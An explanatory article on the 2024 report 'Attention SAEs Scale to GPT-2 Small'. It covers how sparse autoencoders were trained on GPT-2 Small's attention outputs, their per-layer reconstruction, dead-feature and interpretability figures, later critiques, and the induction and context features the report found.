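# "Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small": the February 2024 report on sparse autoencoders for attention layers

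## What did the report train, and how does a sparse autoencoder work on an attention layer?

*Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* is an interim research report in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer a neural network's computations into something people can follow. Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda published it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, on 3 February 2024. They trained twelve sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, a language model of roughly 100 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. There is one for the attention output of each layer, and they released all twelve autoencoders for other researchers to use. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activation vector, the list of numbers at some point inside the model, as a sum of a few directions from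 a large learned dictionary.

The project grew out of MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs research fellows with mentors in AI safety. Nanda was a mentor in the winter 2023-24 cohort. The same four authors had already tried the method on a much smaller model in a two-week research sprint, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (16 January 2024). The February report was the second of four posts. The other two followed in March and June, ending with *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis*, and Conmy (2024) collected all four in *Attention Output SAEs*. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) then turned the series into a paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, with Joseph Bloom as a fifth author. It appeared at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. The February report is short and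 relies on the January post for its method. The exact definitions and most of the training settings are in the paper.

Nanda suggested the original idea, and he and Conmy advised throughout. Kissane trained the SAEs, looked through random features, identified the new kinds of feature and built the web pages for browsing them. Krzyzanowski also examined random features and wrote automated checks for certain kinds of feature. Kissane therefore both trained the SAEs and helped judge how good they were, which is normal for a project of this size.

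### Tokens, heads and the trouble with single components

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, GPT-2 Small keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, and each of the model's 12 layers adds to it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. The attention part is divided into 12 attention heads that work in parallel, so the model has 144 heads in all.

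Individual neurons and attention heads often do more than one job. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such components are usually called "polysemantic". One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. This works tolerably well as long as only a few features are active at once.

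Heads have a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* examined a head best known for induction, which means predicting that the current token will be followed by the same token that followed it earlier in the text. Replacing the head's output with its average also worsened predictions outside induction. On tokens where a feature for variable names in code was active, the loss (the model's prediction error) rose from 0.26 to 0.77, while doing the same to a different head left it at 0.26. Several heads can also contribute to what looks like one job. A head can therefore be too broad a unit for one purpose and too narrow for another, which is the case for studying directions in the layer's output instead.

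### From a head's output to a sparse sum

At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one. These weights are positive and add up to one, and together they form the head's attention pattern. From each token's residual stream the head also computes a value vector of 64 numbers, which holds the information available for copying. The head's output, $z$, is the weighted sum of the value vectors. For head $j$, with attention weight $A_{j,s}$ on token $s$ and value vector $\mathbf{v}_{j,s}$,

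$$\mathbf{z}_j = \sum_s A_{j,s}\,\mathbf{v}_{j,s}.$$

Joining the twelve outputs of a layer end to end gives one vector of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, called the concatenated z, or $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$. The layer multiplies this vector by a matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream. The SAEs reconstruct $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$, the vector before this multiplication.

An SAE first encodes the vector and then decodes it. The encoder has one row of weights, $\mathbf{w}_i$, for each feature $i$. It measures how far the input points along that row and passes the answer through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

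$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}} - \mathbf{b}) + c_i\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned offset and $c_i$ sets the feature's threshold. The number $f_i$ is the feature's activation, and for most features on most tokens it should be exactly zero. The decoder then multiplies each activation by that feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, a vector of length one, and adds everything up:

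$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The last term, $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Most of the SAEs have 24,576 directions for a vector of 768 numbers, or 32 times as many directions as dimensions. With that many to choose from, there are endless ways to write the same vector as a sum, and most of them would mean nothing to a reader. The training loss narrows the choice by making activity costly. In the recipe from Bricken and colleagues, which the authors followed closely, the loss is the average over the training data of

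$$\|\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}} - \hat{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{cat}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{cat}}$ is the reconstruction, meaning the sum above without the error term. The first part punishes bad reconstructions. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges the SAE for the total size of its activations, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price. A higher price gives fewer active features and a rougher copy. What one really wants to penalise is the number of active features, but a count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the sum stands in for it. The unit length of the directions matters too. Without it, training could halve every activation, double every direction and pay half the penalty for the same reconstruction.

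This loss does not include GPT-2 Small's next-token predictions. Bricken and colleagues saw that as an advantage in their own work. If a feature has a sensible effect on the model's predictions, that is some evidence that the feature is real, because training did not directly optimize for the effect.

### Why the authors used z

The authors could have trained on the layer's final output, $W_O\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$. They expected to find the same features either way because that output is a linear transformation of $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$, and *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* called the difference "basically a technicality". This expectation is reasonable but not guaranteed to hold. Multiplying by $W_O$ stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the same reconstruction error can add more to the loss on one side of the matrix than on the other, and an SAE with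 a limited dictionary might learn different features as a result.

Kissane and colleagues chose to train on $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$ because it keeps the heads' outputs separate. Its first 64 numbers come from the first head, the next 64 from the second, and so on. After $W_O$, the contributions of all twelve heads are added together in the same 768 coordinates. They also preferred one SAE for the whole layer to a separate SAE for each head, because a feature might exist only as a combination of several heads' outputs, and twelve separate dictionaries would split it.

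Keeping the heads apart makes two attribution tools possible. Weight-based head attribution uses the decoder. Cut a feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ into twelve slices of 64 numbers, one per head, and measure the length of each slice. The share of head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_{i,k}\|_2}{\sum_{j}\|\mathbf{d}_{i,j}\|_2}.$$

In an invented layer with three heads, suppose a feature's slices have lengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The squares of these lengths add up to one because the feature's direction has length one. The lengths themselves sum to 1.4, so the first head's share is 0.8 / 1.4, or 57%, the second's is 43% and the third's is zero.

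The score is stricter than it looks in a layer with twelve heads, because the lengths of many small slices add up in the denominator. If one head's slice had length 0.9 and the other eleven had lengths of about 0.13 each, the first head would hold 81% of the squared length but only 38% of the attribution. A feature that passes a 50% cut-off, such as the one the report later uses to look for induction features, is therefore heavily concentrated in one head.

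Direct feature attribution (DFA) starts from the encoder and works on a particular piece of text. Leaving aside the constant bias terms, a feature's activation before the ReLU is a dot product between its encoder row and $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$, and a dot product over the whole vector is the sum of the dot products over its slices. Each slice of z is itself a weighted sum of value vectors. Substituting one into the other gives

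$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}} = \sum_j \mathbf{w}_{i,j} \cdot \mathbf{z}_j = \sum_j \sum_s A_{j,s}\,(\mathbf{w}_{i,j} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{j,s}).$$

Each pair of head and source token now has its own number. Summing these numbers over source tokens gives DFA by head, and summing them over heads gives DFA by source token.

Suppose a feature for "text about the weather" is active and two heads attend to three earlier tokens. In the table below, which again uses invented numbers, each cell is a head's attention weight on a token times the dot product of that head's encoder slice with the token's value vector.

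| | "rain" | "the" | "coat" | Total by head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 | 2.9 |
| Head B | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Total by token | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.6 |

Head A supplies 2.9 of the 3.6, and the token "rain" supplies 3.0 of the 3.6 across all heads. If the bias terms added up to −0.6, the feature's activation would be 3.0. Head B puts most of its attention on "coat" but contributes little from that token, which you couldn't tell from the attention pattern alone.

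A reader of the January post objected that the ReLU is not linear, so this split should not be possible. The authors replied that they always decompose the number before the ReLU. That number equals the activation whenever the feature is active, so the split is valid for active features. A bigger limitation is that DFA takes the attention pattern as given. In the example, it attributes the activation to "rain" but cannot explain why Head A put a weight of 0.7 on that token. The later paper lists this as a limitation.

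The two tools can also give different results. For one feature of the two-layer model, DFA picked out a head that the decoder weights did not, which the authors called a "weird anomaly" that they did not fully understand. This may be partly because the encoder and decoder have separate weights. Bricken and colleagues found that an SAE's encoder rows point in different directions from the matching decoder directions, which helps the SAE tell similar features apart. Decoder slices describe what a feature writes into the reconstruction, whereas DFA describes what activated the feature, and a head can contribute more to one than to the other.

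### The training recipe

Kissane and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in stretches of 128 tokens. They collected the activations in a buffer and shuffled them so that a single training step would not consist of neighbouring tokens from one document. They trained their SAEs on hundreds of millions to billions of activations, depending on the SAE. Ten of the twelve GPT-2 SAEs have 24,576 features, and those for layers 5 and 7 have 49,152. They used Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of about 0.001. Each SAE took one night to train on a single rented A100 graphics processor, so people without the backing of a laboratory could do this kind of work.

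The L1 penalty seems to have varied by layer. File names on Neuronpedia appear to record a coefficient of 1.1 for the layer 6 SAE (*6-ATT-KK*) and 1.3 for the layer 10 SAE (*10-ATT-KK*). That fits the authors' stated aim of roughly 20 active features per token with 80% of the loss recovered. The sparsity of the finished SAEs is therefore partly a choice and shouldn't be read as a measurement of how many features GPT-2 Small actually uses.

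The fiddliest part of the recipe concerns dead features, which never or almost never activate and so waste space in the dictionary. The authors mostly followed the resampling procedure of Bricken and colleagues. At four points in training, it goes as follows:

1. Find the features that have not activated at all in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Run the SAE on a random batch of 819,200 inputs and record the loss on each.
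3. For every dead feature, draw one of those inputs at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Point the feature's decoder direction at that input. Point its encoder row the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the live features' rows, and set its encoder bias to zero.
5. Clear the optimiser's stored values for everything that changed.

Resampling restarts dead features on the inputs that the SAE currently handles worst, while the short encoder row keeps them from disturbing the rest of the dictionary at first. Even so, Bricken and colleagues reported sudden spikes in the loss after resampling. Kissane and colleagues added their own step, cutting the learning rate to a tenth after each round and raising it back over the next 1,000 steps, presumably to reduce these spikes.

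### What changed since the two-layer model

The January SAE covered one attention layer, the second in a two-layer model called gelu-2l. The table compares how that SAE and the GPT-2 Small SAEs were trained.

| | Two-layer model, January | GPT-2 Small, February |
|---|---|---|
| Layers covered | the second of 2 | all 12 |
| Length of concatenated z | 512 | 768 |
| Number of features | 16,384 | 24,576 (49,152 in layers 5 and 7) |
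| Training text | 80% web text, 20% code | OpenWebText |
| Restart of dead features | random new weights | weights aimed at badly reconstructed inputs, then learning-rate warm-up |
| Hardware for each SAE | one A6000, overnight | one A100, overnight |

In the January SAE, about 12 features were active per token on average (this average is called L0). Its loss recovered was about 87%, meaning that replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction avoided about 87% of the increase in the model's prediction loss caused by zeroing that output. About 24% of its features were dead. The authors read the first 50 features and judged 82% of the live ones interpretable, or about 31 of 38.

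They thought at the time that a wider SAE and Anthropic's resampling scheme would give cleaner results. In February they adopted the resampling and added the warm-up, but mostly kept the same relative width. The two-layer model's SAE already had 32 features per input number (16,384 for 512), and only the SAEs for layers 5 and 7 of GPT-2 Small went to 64. The appendix of the June paper describes the newer resampling as if it applied to both models, but the file name of the released two-layer SAE still lists the January settings, with resampling every 50,000 steps.

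The report stressed how little the method had changed since January, and took this as a reason for optimism about bigger models. The GPT-2 Small SAEs had similar results, often recovering more than 80% of the loss with fewer than 20 active features. But the language model, the training text and the treatment of dead features all changed between January and February, so we cannot attribute a difference between the two sets of results to any one of them.

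## How well did the twelve autoencoders perform, and what do the measurements show?

The authors claimed that their SAEs achieve good reconstruction with few active features, and that most of their SAEs' live features are interpretable. The table below gives the figures from *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* for every layer, counting from 0 as the authors do. The last column, added here, is each dictionary's size multiplied by the share of its features that are not dead.

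| Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Dead features | Interpretable share of live features | Number of live features (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 13% | 97% | 21,400 |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 49% | 87% | 12,500 |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 20% | 95% | 19,700 |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 8% | 75% | 22,600 |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 5% | 100% | 23,300 |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 40% | 82% | 29,500 |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 28% | 75% | 17,700 |
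| 7 | 19 | 83% | 58% | 70% | 20,600 |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 37% | 64% | 15,500 |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 48% | 85% | 12,800 |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 41% | 81% | 14,500 |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 84% | 66% | 3,900 |

The claims mostly hold up. Ten layers recover more than 80% of the loss, while layers 1 and 8 fall a little short. Eight layers meet the claim of "less than 20 features", and the other four narrowly miss it, at 20 or 21. Those same eight layers also recover more than 80% of the loss, so two thirds of the SAEs meet both targets. The raters found most live features interpretable in every layer, and more than 80% of them in seven layers. Layer 8 is the weakest SAE on both loss recovered and interpretability.

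The authors' summary leaves out the dead features, which are the worst results in the table. The share of dead features ranges from 5% in layer 4 to 84% in layer 11. Across all twelve SAEs, about 130,000 of the 344,000 features are dead, or 38%. The percentages can be slightly misleading because the dictionaries in layers 5 and 7 are twice as wide as the others. Layer 7 has a much higher share of dead features than layer 8, for example, but still has about 5,000 more live ones. Layer 11 does have a real shortage, with about 5 live features per input dimension instead of the 32 the design called for.

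### What "80% of the loss recovered" means

As a formula, the score is:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is GPT-2 Small's ordinary loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real vector, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when a vector of zeros replaces it. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

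Suppose the clean loss on some text is 3.3. Zeroing an attention layer raises it to 3.8, and splicing in the SAE raises it to 3.4. The SAE adds 0.1 to the loss and zeroing adds 0.5, so the SAE recovers 80%. Now suppose someone tests an SAE at a point in the model where zeroing raises the loss to 10. If the SAE again adds 0.1, it scores about 98.5%, because zeroing now adds 6.7. The residual stream is a point like this because zeroing it erases everything the model has computed so far, while zeroing one attention layer leaves the rest of the model running.

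We therefore can't use the score to compare SAEs from different parts of a model, as Kissane and colleagues warned in June. They expected residual-stream SAEs to score much higher even when they did more damage, and advised recording the raw losses too. The table has no raw losses, so comparisons between its rows have the same problem. If zeroing layer 0 raised the loss by 5 and zeroing layer 8 raised it by only 0.1, the SAE for layer 0 would raise the loss about twice as much as the one for layer 8 (0.05 against 0.024), despite scoring 99% against 76%.

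Zero ablation may also be too harsh a baseline. An alternative, mean ablation, replaces the layer's output with its average, which removes only the part that varies from token to token. If that raised the loss to 3.6 in the example above, the same SAE would recover 67%. The authors chose zero ablation to match Anthropic's earlier work, where an SAE on an MLP layer had recovered 79%. Conmy later wrote on the forum LessWrong that zero ablation was not "that great a baseline", but that it gave continuity and was easier to explain, since mean ablation requires a choice of text to average over. Conmy added that splicing in an attention SAE affects the loss less than splicing in an MLP or residual-stream SAE. An attention SAE can therefore add little to the loss simply because one attention layer has little effect on its own.

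A comment under the February post shows how easily these percentages cause confusion. A reader who had got a recovery rate of only 40% on GPT-2 Small's MLP layers asked whether SAEs worked there too. The person who replied said that results for MLPs were slightly worse but "nowhere near 40%", that the reader was probably training the SAEs badly, and asked which metric came to 40%. The metric matters because 40% of the loss relative to zeroing, 40% relative to the mean and 40% of the variance in the activations would be quite different results.

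### How the authors judged the features

For the June paper, two of the authors together inspected 30 randomly chosen live features from each SAE. For each feature, they looked at the 20 pieces of text on which it was most active and random examples of weaker activity. They also looked at the earlier tokens and the heads that contributed most, and the next-token predictions that the feature pushed up or down. They called a feature interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and throughout the random ones.

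That is a fairly strict standard, but it still relies on human judgement. Kissane and colleagues expected some mistakes, because a rater could be too confident about a feature that has several meanings or miss an abstract pattern that is hard to spot in short excerpts. The raters also knew they were looking at their own SAEs.

The June figures differ slightly from the February ones:

| Layer | February | June | 95% confidence interval (June) |
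|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | 82.2% to 99.9% |
| 1 | 87% | 87% | 69.3% to 96.2% |
| 2 | 95% | 97% | 82.8% to 99.9% |
| 3 | 75% | 77% | 57.7% to 90.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 82.8% to 99.9% |
| 5 | 82% | 80% | 61.4% to 92.3% |
| 6 | 75% | 77% | 57.7% to 90.1% |
| 7 | 70% | 70% | 50.6% to 85.3% |
| 8 | 64% | 60% | 40.6% to 77.3% |
| 9 | 85% | 77% | 57.7% to 90.1% |
| 10 | 81% | 80% | 61.4% to 92.3% |
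| 11 | 66% | 63% | 43.9% to 80.1% |

Layer 9 changed the most, falling from 85% to 77%. In the June figures, only four layers exceed 80%, and two more are at exactly 80%.

The June numbers are probably better. In February the authors looked at the first 30 features of each layer and gave percentages for the live ones, so the samples may have been smaller than 30. The 64% for layer 8 cannot come from 30 features, since 19 of 30 is 63% and 20 of 30 is 67%. If the first 30 features of layer 11 were dead at that layer's overall rate, the authors had only about five left to judge.

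With 30 features per layer, the intervals are wide. Each one gives the range of true shares reasonably compatible with the raters' counts. The intervals for layers 8 and 11 extend below 50%, so most live features in those layers are probably interpretable, but this is not certain. The data support a difference between layers 4 and 8, whose intervals don't overlap, but not between layers 8 and 10. Across all twelve layers, the raters accepted 288 of 360 features (80%), with a narrower interval of roughly 76% to 84%. These intervals account only for sampling error. If the raters were too generous throughout, a larger sample would not reveal it.

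### Why are so many features dead?

Kissane and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it activated less than once in 100,000 inputs. A feature for a rare word could activate that rarely and still work properly, so some of the features counted as dead may only be rare. But rarity seems unlikely to explain 84% of a dictionary.

Dead features are not a general problem for SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small. Joseph Bloom trained SAEs on the same model's residual stream and released them in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). Each has about 25,000 features, nearly as many as most of the attention SAEs, and very few are dead. Bloom also used different training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on attention outputs. But later work suggests that attention outputs are harder to train SAEs on.

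Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many dimensions different activations really use. They collected 10 million activation vectors and computed their singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They then calculated the effective rank:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

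The effective rank would be 768 if GPT-2 Small's vectors varied equally in all 768 directions, and 384 if they varied equally in half of the directions and not at all in the others. Attention outputs typically had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of GPT-2, the effective rank was 515 for the attention output, 703 for the MLP output and 656 for the residual stream.

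Wang and colleagues think SAE features die because they start as random directions in the whole space, while the activations occupy only part of it. Before training, they found the directions in which the activations vary most, projected the random decoder directions onto them, and set the encoder to match. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 features of which 50 were active at a time, this reduced the average number of dead features from about 16,000 to 4.

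Their main result is a drop in dead features from 87% to under 1% in an SAE with a million features. The new initialization alone still left many features dead at that size, and the rest of the improvement came from SparseAdam, a version of the Adam optimizer that updates a feature only when it is active. Ordinary Adam also keeps a running average of past gradients for inactive features, which can distort a feature's update when it finally activates.

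It is less clear how far this applies to the GPT-2 Small SAEs. Kissane trained on z, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on the attention output after $W_O$. They found that $W_O$ contributes strongly to the low rank by compressing z into fewer dimensions. We should therefore expect z to have a higher effective rank than the 515 they found for GPT-2's attention output, and the problem to be milder. They plotted the rank of z for three larger models but not for GPT-2. They also left open whether low rank causes feature death or is only correlated with it.

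The per-layer figures are another reason for caution. Low rank would explain why 5% of features are dead in layer 4 and 84% in layer 11 only if the rank of z differed greatly between the two. Sparsity and width probably matter too. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found 80% of 32,768 features dead when 32 were active per token, 55% with 64 and 26% with 128. Wider dictionaries also had higher shares of dead features. Kissane aimed for about 20 active features per token, so many dead features would be expected, and the doubled dictionaries in layers 5 and 7 fit the pattern. Layer 0 doesn't fit, because only 13% of its features are dead even though just 3 are active per token.

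Another possible cause is the average of the activations. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the fact that a feature's input before the ReLU has a constant part and a varying part. For an encoder row $\mathbf{w}_i$ and activations $\mathbf{x}$ with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$,

$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

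Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate gets about −10 from it on every input, and the other coordinates can't raise the total above zero. The feature therefore gets no gradient and is dead before training begins. A feature with a weight of +0.01 is active on every input.

They measure the severity by $\gamma = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\| / \|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|$, the size of the mean relative to the variation. For a test on 100,000 inputs, they derive that roughly a share $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$ of features start out dead in this way, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. That share is practically zero at $\gamma = 1$, about 20% at $\gamma = 5$, and approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of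 0.82 with the measured rate of such dead features. Subtracting the mean before encoding removes the problem.

Simon and colleagues report almost no dead features on GPT-2, but they used the residual stream at layer 6, with 8,192 features and 64 active at a time. The attention SAE for layer 6 reads a different vector, z, and has three times as many features with less than a third as many active. Their result therefore agrees with Bloom's but tells us little about z. They also treat low rank as a separate cause of dead features that subtracting the mean does not fix, and note that a strong sparsity penalty can kill features during training even after a healthy start. Any of these causes could explain the dead features in the attention SAEs. Measuring $\gamma$ and the effective rank of z in all twelve layers would take little work and would help narrow down the cause.

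### Would a random dictionary score as well?

Dead features don't make the live ones wrong, so a more serious worry is that an SAE could score well on reconstruction and interpretability without finding the directions the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by deliberately weakening SAEs and checking whether their scores fell.

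They began with artificial data whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active, which matched the data exactly. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions, and one of them found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, the first three types recovered 7% to 9%, and TopK recovered 43%. The 32 features per dimension and 20 active features happen to match the attention SAEs closely. The four types did not include the one Kissane used, an older design with a ReLU and an L1 penalty.

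For real language models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines in which part of the SAE stays random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights are random and never change, while the thresholds and the decoder train normally.

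They ran these mainly on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The results for one SAE type with 160 active features were:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Finding a known concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

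The interpretability test had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. Guessing would score 0.50. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

Some of these results fall short of a match with fully trained SAEs. The completely frozen decoders and encoders reconstruct the activations much worse, and the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on finding concepts and 20 of 30 on changing facts. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest, but it is also the least random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to the start, so it can turn substantially towards something meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with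 such a target. The variance explained fell to 0.69, but the other two scores in the table held up fairly well, at 0.64 and 0.68.

The frozen encoder is the most informative control for interpretability ratings, because raters judge a feature mostly by the texts that activate it, and here random weights largely determine those texts. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7, so some features will look meaningful even with an untrained encoder.

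These experiments used neither GPT-2 nor attention outputs, and their SAEs had 80 to 320 active features where the attention SAEs have about 20 or fewer, so the numbers don't carry over directly. The criticism doesn't affect the L0 and dead-feature columns, which are plain counts, but it does affect the other two. A loss recovered of 80% shows that the SAE keeps most of what the model needs from a layer, but it is weak evidence that the dictionary contains GPT-2 Small's own features. The 80% interpretable share has no control group. The human raters may have been stricter than the automated test, in which case random features would do worse under their rules, but we don't know by how much. Rating frozen versions of the twelve SAEs blind alongside the originals would answer that question, and each frozen version would take about a night to train.

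## What features did the report find, and how strong was the evidence?

The authors sorted the features they examined into families, groups that do the same job for different tokens or contexts. In January, they had found three families in the two-layer model. Induction features predict that a token will follow the same token it followed earlier in the text. Local context features are active for a short stretch with a clear end, such as a question. High-level context features stay active through most of a text on some subject, such as pets. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports all three again, along with five families they had not seen before. The most careful evidence comes from the two-layer model, and most of it concerns a single feature for the word "board".

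### A close look at one feature

When a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the "board" feature is active on the second "black", where induction suggests that "board" comes next. Induction usually takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "board" carries the information that "black" came before. When "black" appears again, the later head (the induction head) attends to the position with that information and copies "board" from it.

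Kissane and colleagues checked whether the "board" induction feature is active only in this context (specificity) and whenever this context occurs (sensitivity). They wrote a simple rule that flags every token where "board" would come next by strict induction, and compared the flags with the feature's activations. Strong activations nearly always matched the rule, but weak ones included many false positives. Some of these were looser cases of "board" induction that the rule missed, and the researchers suspected that the small dictionary and interference between features explained others.

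To test the feature's sensitivity, the researchers looked for places where the rule flagged "board" but the feature stayed inactive. They found 68 in a million tokens, read them all, and concluded that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction in each, often because a stronger case of induction pointed to another token. Even so, the correlation between the feature's activation and the rule's yes-or-no answer was only 0.50, which they attributed partly to the crudeness of the rule.

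The researchers also tested two rival explanations. If the feature were a general induction feature, it should respond to any repeated pair of tokens, but on random repeated text it was active only for "board". If it only signaled that "board" was likely to come next, it should be active after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it was active there only when they added "chalkboard" earlier in the text.

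The feature's effects also fit the explanation. It raises the score of "board" more than that of any other token. Removing the feature from the reconstruction across 10 million tokens increased the loss, and 82% of the total increase fell on tokens where "board" was the correct next token. The researchers used direct feature attribution (DFA) to find where the feature came from. Head 1.6 (head 6 of layer 1, counting both from zero) accounted for 94% of the variance, here meaning its share of the summed squares of all heads' contributions. Most of the variance by source token came from earlier "board" tokens, and for activations above 5 their share was over 99.9%.

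The report's local context example is active in questions starting with "Which". It makes the model more likely to predict a question mark, and three heads each explain more than 10% of its variance. Earlier "Which" tokens explain more than half of the variance, and over 95% for activations above 2. Studying one head at a time could miss this kind of feature. But when a text had several "Which" tokens, the heads didn't always attend to the same one, so the SAE may have merged a few slightly different features into one.

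The pets feature works more simply. One head can attend to earlier words such as "dog" or "veterinary" and copy that information forward, and the feature then makes further pet words more likely. Words from a handmade list of pet terms explained over 90% of the variance for activations above 2.

These case studies are good evidence that the method can find real, understandable features. They are weaker evidence of how often it does so, because the authors chose just three of more than 12,000 live features to study in depth. The authors did no comparable studies for the February report. For GPT-2 Small, they relied on the same kind of quick inspection as in their interpretability ratings, and called the results "signs of life". The report illustrates induction with a layer 5 feature that predicts a hyphen, but readers have to browse the feature pages for examples of the two context families.

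### Counting induction features automatically

Krzyzanowski's automated test gives broader evidence for one family. It has a selection step based on the SAE's weights and a behaviour step based on text:

1. Select the features with at least 50% of their weight-based attribution in head 6.9, the induction head in layer 6.
2. For each feature, find the token whose prediction it raises most. Call it B.
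3. Take 200 random examples containing B. The feature should be inactive just before B the first time a pair "A B" appears, and active on A when the pair appears again.
4. Count the feature as an induction feature if it behaves this way at least 60% of the time.

The choice of head was reasonable: 6.9 is the only layer 6 head among the eight with the highest induction scores on Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page. Here are the results next to those from January:

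| | Two-layer model | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution needed for selection | 60% to head 1.6 | 50% to head 6.9 |
| Selected features that passed | 450 of 586 (77%) | 117 of 158 (74%) |
| Attribution of controls | under 10% | under 20% |
| Controls that passed | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | none (number tested not given) |

The similar pass rates suggest that the link between induction heads and induction features also holds in a larger model. The test also supports head attribution, since the selection step uses only weights and the behaviour step uses only activations and predictions.

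The test is still crude, as the authors said in January, when they expected many false positives and false negatives. A feature can pass even if it doesn't behave as expected 40% of the time. The test also doesn't use DFA to check that the information came from the earlier B, though the authors had planned to add this in later versions. The report doesn't explain why the cut-offs changed between the two models.

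The controls are rather weak. A random feature is unlikely to be active exactly where a token is about to repeat, so it would fail even if the test were poor at separating induction from similar behaviour. Features from other heads that copy earlier tokens would be a harder control. The selection step also misses induction features that several heads share. The 158 candidates are about 0.9% of layer 6's live features, compared with about 5% in the two-layer model, but a single head is less likely to reach a 50% share among twelve heads than among the two-layer model's eight, so the lower percentage doesn't show that induction matters less in GPT-2 Small.

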